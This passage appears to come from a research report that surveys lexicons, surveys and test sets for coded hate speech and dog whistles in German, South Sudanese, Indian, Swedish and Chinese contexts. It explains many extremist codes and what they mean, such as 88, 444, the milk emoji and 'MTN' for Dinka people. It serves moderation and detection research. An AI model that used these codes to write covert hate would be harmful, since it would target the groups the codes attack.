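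News reports can also change an entry's meaning by shortening it. A BfV web page on "secular pro-Palestinian extremism" covers the watermelon. The Jerusalem Post presents a watermelon slice as an identifying symbol in itself and gives a map of Israel drawn as a watermelon as a further example. *German intelligence agency launches new initiative on antisemitic codes and extremist narratives*, from the European Jewish Congress, mentions only the map. A lexicon based on the Jerusalem Post's summary would flag many more posts than one based on the European Jewish Congress's.

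### An archive of codes on TikTok

The artists Ana Zibelnik and Jakob Ganslmeier, who live in The Hague, have collected far-right codes for eight years. Worldcrunch reports that in three days they found more than 1,800 German-language TikTok accounts using these codes. Their archive contains thousands of screenshots and video clips.

Although the count shows that such accounts were easy to find, it doesn't measure how common they are on TikTok, because the artists went looking for them and the article gives no rule for deciding which accounts qualified. There is also no sign that a second person checked the classifications independently, as the annotators did for the small hand-labelled set behind Silent Signals.

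Worldcrunch prints a condensed version of the artists' glossary with 27 entries. Sixteen of them are emojis or combinations of emojis. A glass of milk can stand for white superiority, because white nationalists associate being able to digest milk with Nordic ancestry. An aeroplane can be a call for more deportations. The BfV's section on online symbols describes the triple parentheses and picture memes such as Pepe the Frog, but doesn't cover emojis.

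Several newer codes make sense only to someone who knows the older insignia. Two lightning bolt emojis replace the SS runes, a raised-arm emoji imitates the Hitler salute, and "Never lose your smile" alludes to the grinning skull of the SS. The BfV's brochure marks all three original signs as punishable.

The artists also record which signs appear together. Ganslmeier regards a milk emoji as harmless under a recipe, but not on a profile with runes, German flags and the number 88. Black, white and red hearts form the colours of the German Empire's flag only as a set. A system could use this to disambiguate, by looking for the combination and ignoring a single heart.

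Other entries fit the idea of hidden hate much more loosely. Some users post the common English expression "well well well" under news of violence by migrants to suggest they are not surprised. The sheep emoji mocks people who supposedly can't think for themselves, which is an insult but not obviously a coded one. The blue heart shows support for the far-right party Alternative for Germany, and many people who post it may not know any of the other codes. Counting all of these as hidden hate would exaggerate how common it is.

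The artists searched German-language accounts, and a few of the 27 entries depend on German words: 88, a party slogan used as a hashtag, and 444, which stands for *Deutschland den Deutschen* ("Germany for the Germans") because D is the fourth letter. But eight entries are English phrases, so a German lexicon needs some English terms. It may also need Turkish ones. FaTRex (2026), a German centre that specializes in the Turkish far right, published a German-language brochure on that movement's codes and symbols in November 2026, with contributions from several academics.

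### Concepts instead of words

Unlike all of these lists, the Decoding Antisemitism project organized its guide by idea, with words as examples of how people express or imply each one. Scholars in Berlin and London started the project in 2020. In the project's *Decoding Hate*, its leader reports that 25 to 30 linguists, historians, sociologists and computer scientists worked on the project. They annotated more than 300,000 online comments in English, German and French and condensed the results into 40 concepts, which they published in October 2024.

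The word "Zionist" has an ordinary political meaning, so a word list that included it would flag many innocent posts. The project found that people also use it as a substitute for "Jew", in claims such as "Zionists run the media" or "Zionists control the banks". Both claims allege secret Jewish control, and an annotator who knows that concept can recognize it even if the writer uses another word. The project shared this evidence with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In July 2024 Meta tightened its policy on such uses of the term.

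A more difficult example is "Dan is not suicidal", which people repeatedly write under posts by the influencer Dan Bilzerian, who blames world events on hidden Jewish power. The sentence doesn't mention Jews, but it implies that if Bilzerian dies, the supposed conspirators will have murdered him and disguised his death as suicide. This idea echoes stories about the financier Jeffrey Epstein. A list could include the sentence, but it wouldn't match the same claim about anyone else.

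The project's successor, Decoding Hate, is extending the method to anti-Black racism, anti-Asian racism and misogyny. Its annotators read whole discussion threads, because a search for known words would miss unknown codes. For each comment they record whether a hateful concept is present and how the writer conveys it: openly, in code, through the surrounding text or in an image. They don't count a comment that remains ambiguous. The "OK" hand gesture, for example, counts as approval unless the surrounding posts clearly invoke its white-supremacist meaning. The TikTok glossary explains the same gesture as the letters W and P, for "White Power", and leaves readers to judge the context.

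The project leader argues that the ideas persist for decades while the vocabulary changes within months, so a guide to concepts should stay useful for longer than a list of words. This is plausible for conspiracy theories, which have a structure that annotators can recognize. A guide to concepts would help less with an arbitrary code such as 28, because annotators can't infer the idea from the number. The method is also labor-intensive, since trained people have to read each comment in context before a model can learn to copy their judgments.

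### Could a program use these lists?

The table compares the main lists with the English glossary.

| List | Intended users | Contents | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BfV, *Rechtsextremismus* | General public | 54 banned organizations, 12 main kinds of sign, a few codes and memes | September 2022 | PDF with many pictures |
| Ministerium für Inneres und Sport Sachsen-Anhalt, handbook | Courts, public offices, schools, citizens | Logos, flags, slogans, codes, clothing brands, media | May 2026 | PDF and poster |
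| BfV, "Hidden Messages" | Teachers, educators, citizens | Antisemitic terms and images, by theme | May 2026 | 80-page brochure |
| TikTok glossary in Worldcrunch | General readers | 27 entries, mostly emojis | Not stated | Web article |
| Decoding Antisemitism, guide | Researchers and annotators | 40 concepts in three languages | October 2024 | Downloadable book |
| English glossary | Researchers | 340 terms, over 1,000 surface forms | 2023 | Web glossary |

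A program can open all of these files but can make little use of most of them. The BfV offers an accessible PDF of its brochure on the far right, but many entries are pictures of flags and badges. When software extracts the text, the "STRAFBAR!" labels come out in long runs, separated from the pictures they refer to. The numbers 18 and 28 are easy to extract, but a search for them would return prices, ages and dates.

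Emojis are easier to search for than the German terms because each is a character or a short sequence of characters. A search for the exact word *Globalisten* misses the singular *Globalist* and any compound that contains it, and German speakers form compounds freely. The BfV entries that Riegel quotes don't list such variants.

Different versions can also cause confusion. A library catalogue lists the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz's *Rechtsextremismus* (2022) at 71 pages, while a copy in a Bonn library's digital collection has 84 pages and no printed date. The most recent ban mentioned in that copy is from June 2021. The opening of the foreword doesn't distinguish the editions, because it is the same as in *Rechtsextremismus* (2018).

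Copyright can also be an obstacle. Regishut's *Antisemitismus erkennen* (2023), a guide from an awareness project in the Berlin police, prohibits sharing or reproducing any part of it without written permission. The Decoding Hate team plans to publish general trends openly but restrict detailed searches to verified institutions, so that its tool doesn't teach people the codes. To repeat the Silent Signals search in German, a researcher would first have to assemble a word list from several of these sources, add the surface forms and find dated examples of each term.

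## How were lexicons for African, Asian and Latin American languages built?

Most lexicons for African, Asian and Latin American languages started as lists of words used to insult or threaten people, collected by peacebuilders, activists and researchers. Only some of those words are dog whistles, so the published totals are a poor measure of how many dog whistles a list contains.

### Surveys and workshops in South Sudan

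PeaceTech Lab, a peacebuilding organization in Washington, has published hate-speech lexicons for several countries. *Hate Speech Lexicons*, a page from the New York design museum Cooper Hewitt, lists Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sudan, Iraq and Yemen among them. It traces the series to Iraqi journalists who had investigated inflammatory language in media coverage.

South Sudan has two of these lexicons. Civil war broke out there in December 2013, broadly between the government of President Salva Kiir, a Dinka, and forces led by Riek Machar, a Nuer. PeaceTech Lab staff invited more than 300 South Sudanese at home and abroad to complete an online survey for *Social Media and Conflict in South Sudan*, published in December 2016. Staff asked for a word or phrase respondents had seen online that could contribute to violence, not one that was only offensive. They also asked for its language and translation,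 where respondents had seen it, why it was inflammatory, and a less inflammatory alternative.

The survey had no question about who was using the words, because contacts at aid organizations had warned that South Sudanese who answered one would be in danger. As a result, the lexicon can't name individual speakers the way the English glossary does when it attributes an example to J.K. Rowling.

Too few people replied to the survey at first, so the team approached church groups and other diaspora networks and held face-to-face sessions in the United States, Kenya and South Sudan. They collected more than 80 completed surveys. South Sudanese advisers from different communities then reviewed a draft. The finished lexicon has 10 full entries, ordered by how often respondents named each term, and a table of 28 shorter entries. Staff had recruited respondents through personal networks, so the order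 reflects which terms these people had noticed and may not match how common the terms were.

The second lexicon covers 2017 and 2018 and has 20 full entries and 10 short ones. The team had less time than for the first lexicon and replaced the survey with small groups of South Sudanese monitors, who searched online for inflammatory terms. Workshop participants in Nairobi checked the results, and expert advisers ranked the terms by how inflammatory and how common they were. Ferroggiaro acknowledges in *Social Media and Conflict in South Sudan II* (2019) that relying on far fewer observers could have biased the interpretations, and that the monitors had less time than survey respondents to record context. However, the new entries include sample posts, which the 2016 lexicon lacks.

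### What local context adds to one entry

MTN is a mobile phone company whose slogan is "everywhere you go". In South Sudan its name is also a code for Dinka people. Both lexicons have an entry for it.

| Field | 2016 lexicon | 2019 lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Fifth | First |
| Covert meaning | Dinkas, as a group that is spreading everywhere | The same, and a way to pick out Dinka travellers for attack |
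| Who uses it | Equatorians (people from the south of the country), or people more widely; respondents disagreed | Equatorians and rebels, and some Dinkas about other Dinkas |
| Related phrases | None | "Unwanted luggage" and similar phrases |
| Evidence | Respondents' accounts | Workshop comments and a sample post |
| Suggested alternatives | "Dinka", "largest tribe", "neighbors" | "Dinka", "South Sudanese" and others |

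An outsider who knew the slogan might guess that "MTN" meant a group of people who seem to be everywhere, but would need to know about local land disputes to see why the term was threatening. Dinkas live in more of the country's states than any other community, and the term plays on a fear that they will take over other people's traditional lands.

People have also extended the code, so that an MTN with "no service" can mean a Dinka who is unarmed and therefore easy to attack. One respondent to the 2016 survey described people stopping vehicles and asking drivers whether any MTN were inside, which had reportedly happened to public transport on the road between Juba, the capital, and Yei. Ferroggiaro writes that the term has led directly to violence. A moderator who didn't know this code would probably read a post about MTN having no service as a complaint about phone reception.

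It often would be one, of course, and neither lexicon gives a rule for telling complaints apart from threats.

### A worldwide list from volunteers

Hatebase let volunteers from anywhere add words, whereas PeaceTech Lab chose its contributors. It launched on 25 March 2013 to help researchers detect the early stages of genocide, according to the Sentinel Project's *Hatebase*. Users could classify a word through an interface like Wikipedia's and record a "sighting" with a location. An application programming interface (API) let other software use the data.

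Knowing the location helps with a term like "MTN", but a sighting shows only that a user reported the word there. A map of sightings partly reflects where the volunteers were.

Hatebase's *The Platform* claims data from more than 95 languages and 175 countries, covering words about nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and class. These numbers don't show how many terms Hatebase had in each language or how many had a covert meaning.

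Hatebase's team retired it in 2022 to work on other projects. They deleted the user data and deprecated the API, but the website remains online "for the time being" as an archive. Researchers can still look up words there, but new studies can't count on live access to the data.

### Uli and the activists behind it

Tattle, an Indian group of technologists, researchers and artists, built its list of abusive words with people who had experienced or responded to online abuse. The list was for its browser extension Uli (Tamil for "chisel"), which blurs such words in a user's social media feed. Arora (2023), who worked on the project, recalls that Hindi, Tamil and Indian English lacked even a simple list of slurs.

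Between July and October 2021, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with more than 30 activists and researchers working on gender and minority rights in South Asia, and collected slurs and offensive phrases from them (*The Uli Dataset*, 2023). They report that some of the activists suggested treating Indian English as a distinct language because it mixes in words from other Indian languages. A list of American insults would not include those words.

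Participants thought it acceptable for the Uli tool to hide some harmless posts if this protected the person under attack. A list for this purpose can include ambiguous words that would cause too many false alarms if a platform used them to delete posts for everyone.

The list has grown through further rounds of crowdsourcing. DW Akademie described it as a database of over 500 terms. Over two weeks in late 2023, contributors added more than 50 words in Malayalam, a language of southern India, and over 300 annotations. Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2023) credits Akash SS of the Citizen Digital Foundation with leading most of the Malayalam work. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), which supported the project, reported that by April 2024 the list had more than 600 entries in four languages, with notes on meaning, usage and severity.

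Even a local expert may know only part of a language's vocabulary. Dharini Priscilla, one of the Tamil annotators, says in Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024) that many Tamil slurs vary from city to city. Groups may also reclaim a slur and use it about themselves. Uli partly deals with these problems by letting users add their own words and ask Tattle to remove words from the shared list.

In the team's own data, a listed word was weak evidence of gendered abuse by itself. The team collected nearly 1.3 million tweets by searching for terms on the list and by gathering posts from known abusers and replies to prominent women. Most of the tweets were not gendered abuse.

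Unlike Hatebase, Uli is still active. Tattle's *What is Uli* (2026) describes a redesign that should make the list easier to browse, and workshops on online abuse that reached more than 500 people in six months.

### Three academic lexicons

The Multilingual Offensive Lexicon (MOL) consists of 1,000 offensive words and expressions that a linguist picked out of HateBR, a 2022 collection of 7,000 Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians' Instagram accounts. The lexicon records whether each term is explicit or implicit and whether it depends on context. For 150 terms, it also records which group the term attacks. Three annotators judged whether terms depended on context, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.73.

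Native speakers then translated the terms into English, Spanish, French, German and Turkish, adapting them where they could. About 10% had no suitable translation, including "bolsonazi", a blend of "Nazi" and the name of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. Like a translated version of the English glossary, these lists miss codes that exist only in the target language.

This limits the usefulness of the Spanish list in most of Latin America. Spanish vocabulary also varies between countries. Meta's moderation system partly accounts for this with separate slur lists for different markets, one of which combines Chile, Uruguay, Argentina and Paraguay, according to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*.

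Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2024) built HateLexicon in *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection* by paying 13 annotators in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to supply terms in Portuguese, English, German, Hindi and Swahili. The annotators chose where to look for terms, and others from the same country checked their suggestions. The annotators provided 261 terms, each with a country, a short description and one or more labels: slur, name of a target group, or neutral word that often appears in hateful contexts.

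The researchers used the lexicon to choose training examples for a hate-speech classifier. With 96 examples, the classifier's F1 score in Hindi was 0.52 when they prioritized examples containing listed terms and 0.46 when they chose at random. In German, the scores were 0.55 and 0.53. This suggests that the lexicon helps with hate speech in general, but the experiment did not measure whether the classifier could detect covert meanings.

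HurtLex covers far more languages, but most of its content comes from translation. It began with *Le parole per ferire* ("Words to Hurt"), a 17-category Italian list by the linguist Tullio De Mauro. Bassignana, Basile and Patti expanded the list through semi-automatic translation and expert annotation, using MultiWordNet and BabelNet, databases that link words with the same sense across languages (*Hurtlex*, 2018). The University of Turin says HurtLex covers more than 50 languages.

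This method works best for insults that many cultures share. It can find a covert meaning only if the database already lists it, and a general-purpose database is unlikely to list "Dinka" as a sense of "MTN". Translation can also produce words that are harmless in the new language because the Italian insult has no equivalent there. In 2022 a separate team published a cleaned and expanded version of the Greek list.

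### Counting codes instead of insults

To count the dog whistles in these lexicons, someone would have to judge for every entry whether most listeners would hear only an innocent meaning. None of the projects did this, although some recorded information that would help in making that judgment.

HateLexicon comes closest to a dog-whistle lexicon, because its annotators could label a term as both neutral and a slur. The table leaves out terms with a target-group label.

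| Country | Annotators | Total terms | Slur only | Neutral only | Both neutral and slur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3 | 45 | 11 | 30 | 0 |
| Germany | 4 | 50 | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| India | 4 | 50 | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 116 | 43 | 21 | 6 |

Only 25 of the 261 terms have both labels, and 18 of these are German. For Brazil, India and Kenya combined, 7 of 211 terms (about 3%) have both. These figures are approximate, partly because the published categories add up to 253 terms instead of 261. The Brazilian total is a particularly misleading measure of hateful vocabulary because two-thirds of the entries are neutral words such as *hora* ("hour").

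The double label is also an imperfect test for a dog whistle. The name of an animal could be both neutral and a slur, but everyone understands the insult when someone uses it about a person. Conversely, the Indian list includes the English word "peaceful" as a term for Muslims, and the annotators labelled it only as a slur. It has an obvious innocent meaning, so it is probably a better example of a dog whistle than some terms with both labels. Its description is just "Muslim people", with no explanation of how the word got this meaning.

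Different labels in the MOL would give very different counts of dog whistles. The annotators marked 388 of its 1,000 terms as dependent on context, but these include words such as "worm", which is an open insult when it refers to a person. The linguist classified only 49 entries as implicit, including "go back to the cage", which implies that someone is a criminal. Even these are not all dog whistles, because an indirect hint can be clear to everyone.

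The 2016 lexicon for South Sudan defines its terms in enough detail to attempt a hand count of those with an innocent meaning that could hide the hostile one. On a generous reading, 3 of the 10 full entries qualify: "MTN", "kokora" and "1991". "Kokora" means "division" in Bari and can also mean federalism, but it recalls a 1983 decree that split the southern region and ordered people from elsewhere to leave Equatoria. "1991" refers to a massacre of Dinka civilians by Nuer forces in Bor, which Dinka leaders have mentioned to stir up anger against the Nuer.

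By the same reading, 6 of the 20 entries in the 2019 lexicon count as coded. The additional ones are a word for Arabs or northerners, the name of a council of Dinka elders and a name that belonged to President Kiir's father. Most of the other entries are open insults, such as comparisons to cows or insects. Another reader could easily reach a different total.

Whether a term counts as a dog whistle depends on who is in the out-group. Many South Sudanese adults would immediately recognize the reference to 1991, but a moderator in another country might see only a date. If the out-group has to include most people in South Sudan, "1991" is openly provocative and "MTN" may be the only clear dog whistle in the 2016 list. "MTN" is also the only one of the 10 full entries that PeaceTech Lab describes as "coded".

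Uli has no comparable count. Prabhakar (2022), in *Why We Built Uli's Redaction of Slurs Feature*, distinguishes explicit slurs, dog whistles and disguised words, such as English words that sound like a Hindi or Tamil slur, but the project put all of them on one list. Someone who knows the languages could sort the 600 or so entries using the notes on meaning and usage. Sorting HurtLex would be much harder because it would require speakers of more than 50 languages. Hatebase sorted its vocabulary by the characteristic under attack, which doesn't separate coded terms from open slurs.

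## How did Swedish researchers measure what listeners hear?

The lexicons described so far record what a term can mean, but none of them measures how many people hear that meaning. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg measured this for a few Swedish terms. They gave people sentences containing suspected dog whistles and asked them to replace the suspect words. Someone who changes "remigration" to "deportation" shows how they understood it, even if they don't know what a dog whistle is.

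Researchers on the University of Gothenburg's *GRIPES* project argue on its web page that a dog whistle needs some listeners who understand it, but stops working once the whole public understands it well enough to respond. If they are right, one of the most important facts about a term is how many people understand it, and a glossary compiled from articles and wikis can't show this.

### How the survey worked

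*Can political dogwhistles be predicted by distributional methods* (Boholm, Rönnerstrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the survey. The researchers collected possible dog whistles from political messages in Swedish media and chose twelve, but don't explain how. In February and March 2021 they surveyed 1,780 people from a volunteer panel, a sample balanced to match the Swedish population in age, gender and education. Participants read sentences that each contained one suspected dog whistle and replaced it with one or more words that kept the sentence's meaning largely the same.

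An earlier analysis of the answers, *Distributional properties of political dogwhistle representations in Swedish BERT* (Hertzberg, Sayeed and colleagues, 2022), illustrates the task with the sentence "The Swedish unions are controlled by globalists". A participant who replaces "globalists" with "communists" or an antisemitic slur might count as having heard the covert meaning, while one who writes "people concerned with international affairs" has taken the word literally.

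Using a manual that the research group had drafted and refined, coders then sorted the replacements by whether they showed the covert meaning, the literal meaning, or neither. The 2022 data has only a yes-or-no label for whether each replacement showed the covert meaning, so the "no" group presumably includes replacements that the coders couldn't classify.

The two papers describe the instructions differently. Hertzberg and colleagues report that participants had to write what they thought the tested word "really" meant. That wording could have hinted at a hidden meaning and produced more covert answers than a neutral request to preserve the sense of the sentence. It may just be a loose description of the same instruction, but anyone repeating the survey in another language would need the exact wording.

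One advantage of the method is that participants don't have to know that a phrase is coded. American voters who have never consciously decoded "inner city" could still replace it with a phrase about Black people if that came to mind.

### Results for five terms

Hertzberg and colleagues published results for five of the terms, and the percentages below come from their counts. The covert meanings come from the group's later papers, including *Political dogwhistles and community divergence in semantic change* (Boholm and Sayeed, 2023).

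| Term | Literal meaning | Covert meaning | Responses | Covert responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Återvandring* | Remigration, by choice | Deportation | 776 | 268 | 35% |
| *Flyktingpolitik* | Refugee policy | Not specified | 801 | 216 | 27% |
| *Förortsgäng* | Suburban gang | Immigrant gang | 816 | 172 | 21% |
| *Hjälpa på plats* | Help on location | Refusing to accept refugees in Sweden | 788 | 108 | 14% |
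| *Berikar* | Enrich | Immigrants commit crimes and do damage | 813 | 102 | 13% |

"Enrich" is an ironic reply to people who say that immigration enriches Swedish culture. Like "inner city", "suburban gang" names a place to suggest who lives there.

None of the five terms had a covert meaning that most participants picked up, as one would expect from the definition of a dog whistle. A participant whose answer shows the covert meaning isn't necessarily a supporter. An opponent of deportation might replace "remigration" with "deportation" because they distrust politicians who use the word "remigration". The survey can also miss people who know the covert meaning but write the literal one to keep up the pretence.

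The percentages may not be shares of people, because Hertzberg and colleagues describe the totals as "unique" responses. If "unique" means distinct wordings, 50 people who all wrote "deportation" would count only once. But participants would then have written about 800 different replacements for each term, which seems unlikely for a term as simple as "suburban gang". The totals may instead count individual answers after the researchers removed blank ones.

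Comparing the terms with each other is also risky, because each appeared in only one sentence. A sentence about globalists controlling the unions sounds like a conspiracy theory and would probably produce more covert answers than one about globalists at a trade conference. Testing each term in several sentences would show how much the result depends on context.

The survey also included "globalist", which was not among the five terms analysed in 2022. Boholm and colleagues list three covert meanings for it: Jews, opponents of nationalism, and the elite. Someone who has never encountered the antisemitic meaning could still give the answer about elites. A single percentage for "globalist" would combine senses that a dictionary would separate, so it wouldn't show which of them people knew.

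### Why some answers were hard to classify

The researchers measured agreement between coders at the start and again partway through. They then tested whether a language model's representation of the answers reflected the distinction the coders had made.

The researchers put each replacement back into its original sentence and ran the sentence through Swedish Sentence-BERT. This model converts a sentence into 768 numbers, which serve as coordinates that place similar sentences close together. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, a linear support vector machine, to find a flat boundary between covert answers and the rest. They trained it on 70% of the answers and tested it on the remaining 30%. They repeated the test after compressing the 768 numbers to three.

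| Term | Agreement (alpha), first round | Agreement (alpha), second round | F1, three numbers | F1, all 768 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Återvandring* | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| *Flyktingpolitik* | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| *Hjälpa på plats* | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| *Berikar* | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| *Förortsgäng* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

"Remigration" was difficult for both the coders and the classifier, while "suburban gang" was easy for both. "Remigration" seems to have been difficult because its covert and literal answers are similar. In Boholm and colleagues' lists of the words most typical of each kind of answer, the covert words for "remigration" include "deportation" and "send", and the literal words include "move", "return" and "home country". Both sets describe migrants leaving Sweden, and differ mainly in whether the migrants have a choice. If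 someone wrote "send people back to their home country", a coder would have to decide whether "send" implied force, and the model would place the sentence close to literal answers about people returning home.

The same ambiguity exists in ordinary use. Boholm and Sayeed quote a 2022 post from Flashback, a large Swedish discussion forum, in which a user complains that the Sweden Democrats, a right-wing party, talk about voluntary remigration when forced remigration is needed. The user had to add "forced" because "remigration" alone could mean either kind.

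Coders could almost apply a mechanical rule to "suburban gang", because typical covert answers mention immigrants and typical literal ones mention suburbs or young people. For "enrich", the two sets of answers have opposite meanings, with "destroy" and "exploit" in one and "benefit" and "give" in the other. It makes sense that a model built to compare sentence meanings could separate these answers more easily than two descriptions of people leaving a country.

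Perfect agreement on "suburban gang" doesn't prove that everyone who mentioned immigrants recognized a hint from the speaker, though. Some participants may have relied on their own stereotype that gangs in Swedish suburbs consist of immigrants, and the survey can't distinguish them from the others.

The link between agreement and classifier scores is also weaker than these examples suggest. In the first round, "refugee policy" and "remigration" had both the lowest agreement and the lowest F1 scores. In the second round, coders agreed more about "refugee policy" than about "help on location", but the classifier did worse on "refugee policy". With only five terms, one exception matters a good deal. Hertzberg and colleagues also discuss "refugee policy" as if its agreement scores were 0.74 and 0.55, but in their table those figures belong to "remigration".

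The low F1 of 0.72 for "remigration" is partly due to the compression to three numbers, since the score rose to 0.85 with all 768. The high scores need some caution too. The test portion would have had around 30 covert answers for "enrich", so a few errors could change its F1 noticeably. Hertzberg and colleagues don't specify whether F1 covers only the covert answers or averages both classes. This matters because a classifier that never labelled an "enrich" answer as covert would be right 87% of the time.

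The classifier also needed the coders' labels to train on. When the researchers used K-means, a method that sorts items into groups without any labels, the two groups it formed did not match the covert and other answers. A team would therefore still have to code some answers by hand before a classifier could code the rest. Hertzberg and colleagues think their approach would work in many languages with resources similar to those for Swedish, but they warn that the training text affects the results. The Swedish model was trained mostly on news, which may not contain much online slang.

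### Figures that don't match

The papers report different numbers of participants. Boholm and colleagues (2024) reported that 1,045 of the 1,780 people completed the survey, a participation rate of 51%. *Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much of the same team, gives the same sample and rate but only 900 completed surveys. The 51% rate matches 900 completed surveys (50.6%), not 1,045 (58.7%). Hertzberg and colleagues mention a sample of 1,000, which may be rounded.

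Some of the 1,045 responses might be incomplete. In a technical report on a 2022 wave of the Swedish Citizen Panel, LORE (2023) counts a response as complete if the person answered more than 80% of the questions that apply to them. A similar rule could reduce 1,045 responses to 900 complete ones, but this is only a guess because the dog-whistle papers don't name their panel.

For their 2024 study, Boholm and colleagues kept only terms with an alpha above 0.6 that were also common enough on Flashback. They kept "remigration", although its agreement had fallen to 0.55 in the second round reported in 2022. Neither paper explains the change. The coders may have reached a higher score later, after the group revised the manual, or the researchers may have calculated agreement differently for the three-category coding.

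"Help on location", by contrast, scored above 0.6 in both rounds but isn't among the four terms in the 2024 study, which were "enrich", "suburban gang", "remigration" and "globalist". Frequency doesn't obviously explain its absence, since the phrase appeared 1,150 times in the Flashback political posts that the group studied, compared with 227 for "suburban gang". Publishing the final agreement scores for all twelve terms would clear up both cases.

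### What the method costs

A survey provides a kind of evidence that the published lexicons lack. The English glossary's entry for "sex-based rights" relies on an opponent's blog post, and in the German dispute over *Ostküste*, the intelligence agency and a commentator disagree about what the word means. Collecting several hundred replacements for *Ostküste* from German listeners would show whether they connect the word with Jews. It wouldn't show what a particular speaker meant, but it would make it harder for either side to treat its own reading as obvious.

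However, the survey can only test terms that researchers already suspect. Its twelve words came from political messages in the media, so it couldn't find a code that circulated only in a closed forum. Participants could reveal an unexpected meaning for one of the words, but they couldn't add a word to the list. To find new terms, researchers would first need another method, such as searching forum posts or asking people who know the groups involved.

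The yield was also small, with only four of the twelve terms meeting the conditions for the 2024 study and three used in the 2025 study. The English glossary has 340 entries. Boholm and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that surveys are costly, especially on a large scale, and suggested using definitions from existing databases such as the English glossary instead. That would be cheaper, but it would replace the listeners' own words with a lexicographer's, and most languages have no comparable database. In 2025 the team added that only a few dog whistles are active in Swedish politics at any given time, so another round of selection might not find many more.

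The researchers also compare these replacements with forum posts to track how strongly a term is associated with its covert meaning over time, which partly justifies the cost. In May 2026 they published another study of this kind, *Tracking dogwhistles online and through time using distributional semantics* (Boholm, Lindgren and colleagues).

The sample is another limitation. Volunteers who match the population in age, gender and education may still differ from it in political interest. The Swedish Citizen Panel, which may or may not be the panel used here, is an example. About three-quarters of its roughly 70,000 members selected themselves, and none are paid, according to the SOM Institute's *Swedish Citizen Panel Probability-based Recruitment Spring 2022* (2026). People who answer surveys without pay probably follow politics more closely than average, so they may recognize more political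 codes. On the other hand, Boholm and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the sample may have included many people with little exposure to online political debate. A survey that recorded participants' political interest and forum use could test both ideas.

### Do the terms win votes?

"Coded appeals and political gains", a 2024 article by Elina Lindgren and other members of the Gothenburg group, examines how racial dog whistles affect political support, which is a separate question from whether listeners recognize the covert meaning. In their 2025 paper, Boholm and colleagues cite it and four other studies to support the view that dog whistles effectively mobilize support, including votes, because they reach sympathizers without alienating a wider audience.

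The replacement data alone aren't enough to test this claim. The 268 covert answers for "remigration" could have come both from people who welcomed the idea of deportation and from people who were appalled by it. To measure the effect on votes, researchers would need to show comparable groups of voters the same political message in coded, explicit or neutral wording, and compare their support for the politician. Giving the same voters a replacement task afterwards would also show whether the coded version worked only on those who understood it.

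## Which test sets outside English include coded language?

Outside English, Chinese has the most test material for coded language. Test sets in other languages mostly lack a label for coded terms, although their builders often say they cover "implicit" or "disguised" hate. Both descriptions can include items that don't depend on a word with two meanings, and so don't test whether a system recognises a dog whistle. One Chinese post, for example, describes people from Henan province as hardworking and best suited to sweeping the streets. The insult is implicit, but any reader of Chinese can understand it. A misspelt slur is disguised, but it usually has no innocent meaning.

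### A Chinese word game

Despite its name, the Chinese dataset DogWhistle takes its items from a word game. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Blow the Dog Whistle*, collected them from the records of Decrypto Online, a game for two teams of two players. Each team has four words hidden from its opponents. One player writes clues to three of the words, and their partner has to match each clue to its word. A player might write "hand waving" for "taxi" or "3.14" for "circle". From the second round on, the opponents also try to break the code using clues from earlier rounds.

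Players had to rely on meaning because the game rejected any clue that shared a character with a hidden word, and they weren't allowed to hint at a word's length, position or abbreviation. They had one minute to write their clues.

The researchers made two tasks from these records. In the insider task, a model sees the four hidden words and picks the one that a clue refers to. In the outsider task, it sees only earlier clues, grouped by the word they referred to, and picks the group that a new clue belongs to. The game had already recorded the right answers, so the researchers needed no annotators. The dataset has nearly 288,000 clues to about 1,900 hidden words, and a tenth of the clues are for testing.

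| | Insider task | Outsider task |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 88.9% | 43.1% |
| Best language model (ALBERT-xxlarge) | 76.1% | 34.6% |
| Best word-similarity method | 56.2% | 31.4% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

These models are from 2020 or earlier, so the gap between them and people doesn't measure how current systems perform. Their mistakes still show what the test measures. BERT, for example, failed to connect "Dancing Pallbearers", then a new meme, with "Grim Reaper". Making that connection requires knowledge of popular culture but not of any hateful group. The hidden words came from a common dictionary, and players had instructions to avoid offensive content.

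DogWhistle therefore tests shared allusions more than hateful speech. It also doesn't test whether someone can notice that a phrase might be a dog whistle, which is the hardest part of recognising one. Every clue in the game is a code, whereas most people who write "cosmopolitan" don't intend a coded meaning. The outsider task is somewhat closer to what a moderator does when inferring a meaning from earlier posts, but even people did only 18 points better than guessing on it.

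### Chinese posts and a list of 830 terms

ToxiCN, released in 2023, contains 12,011 real posts from the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the forum Tieba. According to the survey *Chinese Offensive Language Detection* (2024), ToxiCN's labels cover whether a post is offensive, whether it is hate speech, which group it attacks and how it expresses the hostility. The set comes with a lexicon of insults, which its builders used to give classifiers extra information about the words in a post.

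An earlier set, *SWSR* (2021), covers sexism on the social network Weibo and also has a lexicon, which its builders made by merging and expanding existing Chinese lists. They had found only 39 Chinese terms in Hatebase, which claimed to cover more than 95 languages but had few terms for some of them.

Bai, Yin and colleagues (2025) say in *STATE ToxiCN* that neither lexicon explains its terms, so they built a new one while relabelling 8,029 posts from ToxiCN. For each post, annotators marked the words that name a target and the words about that target, and recorded whether the statement is hateful and which group it attacks. At least two of the 16 annotators labelled each post, and experts settled disagreements. Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.61 for the words about the target to 0.75 for the group. The team discarded posts without a clear target, which may have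 removed some of the subtler hostility.

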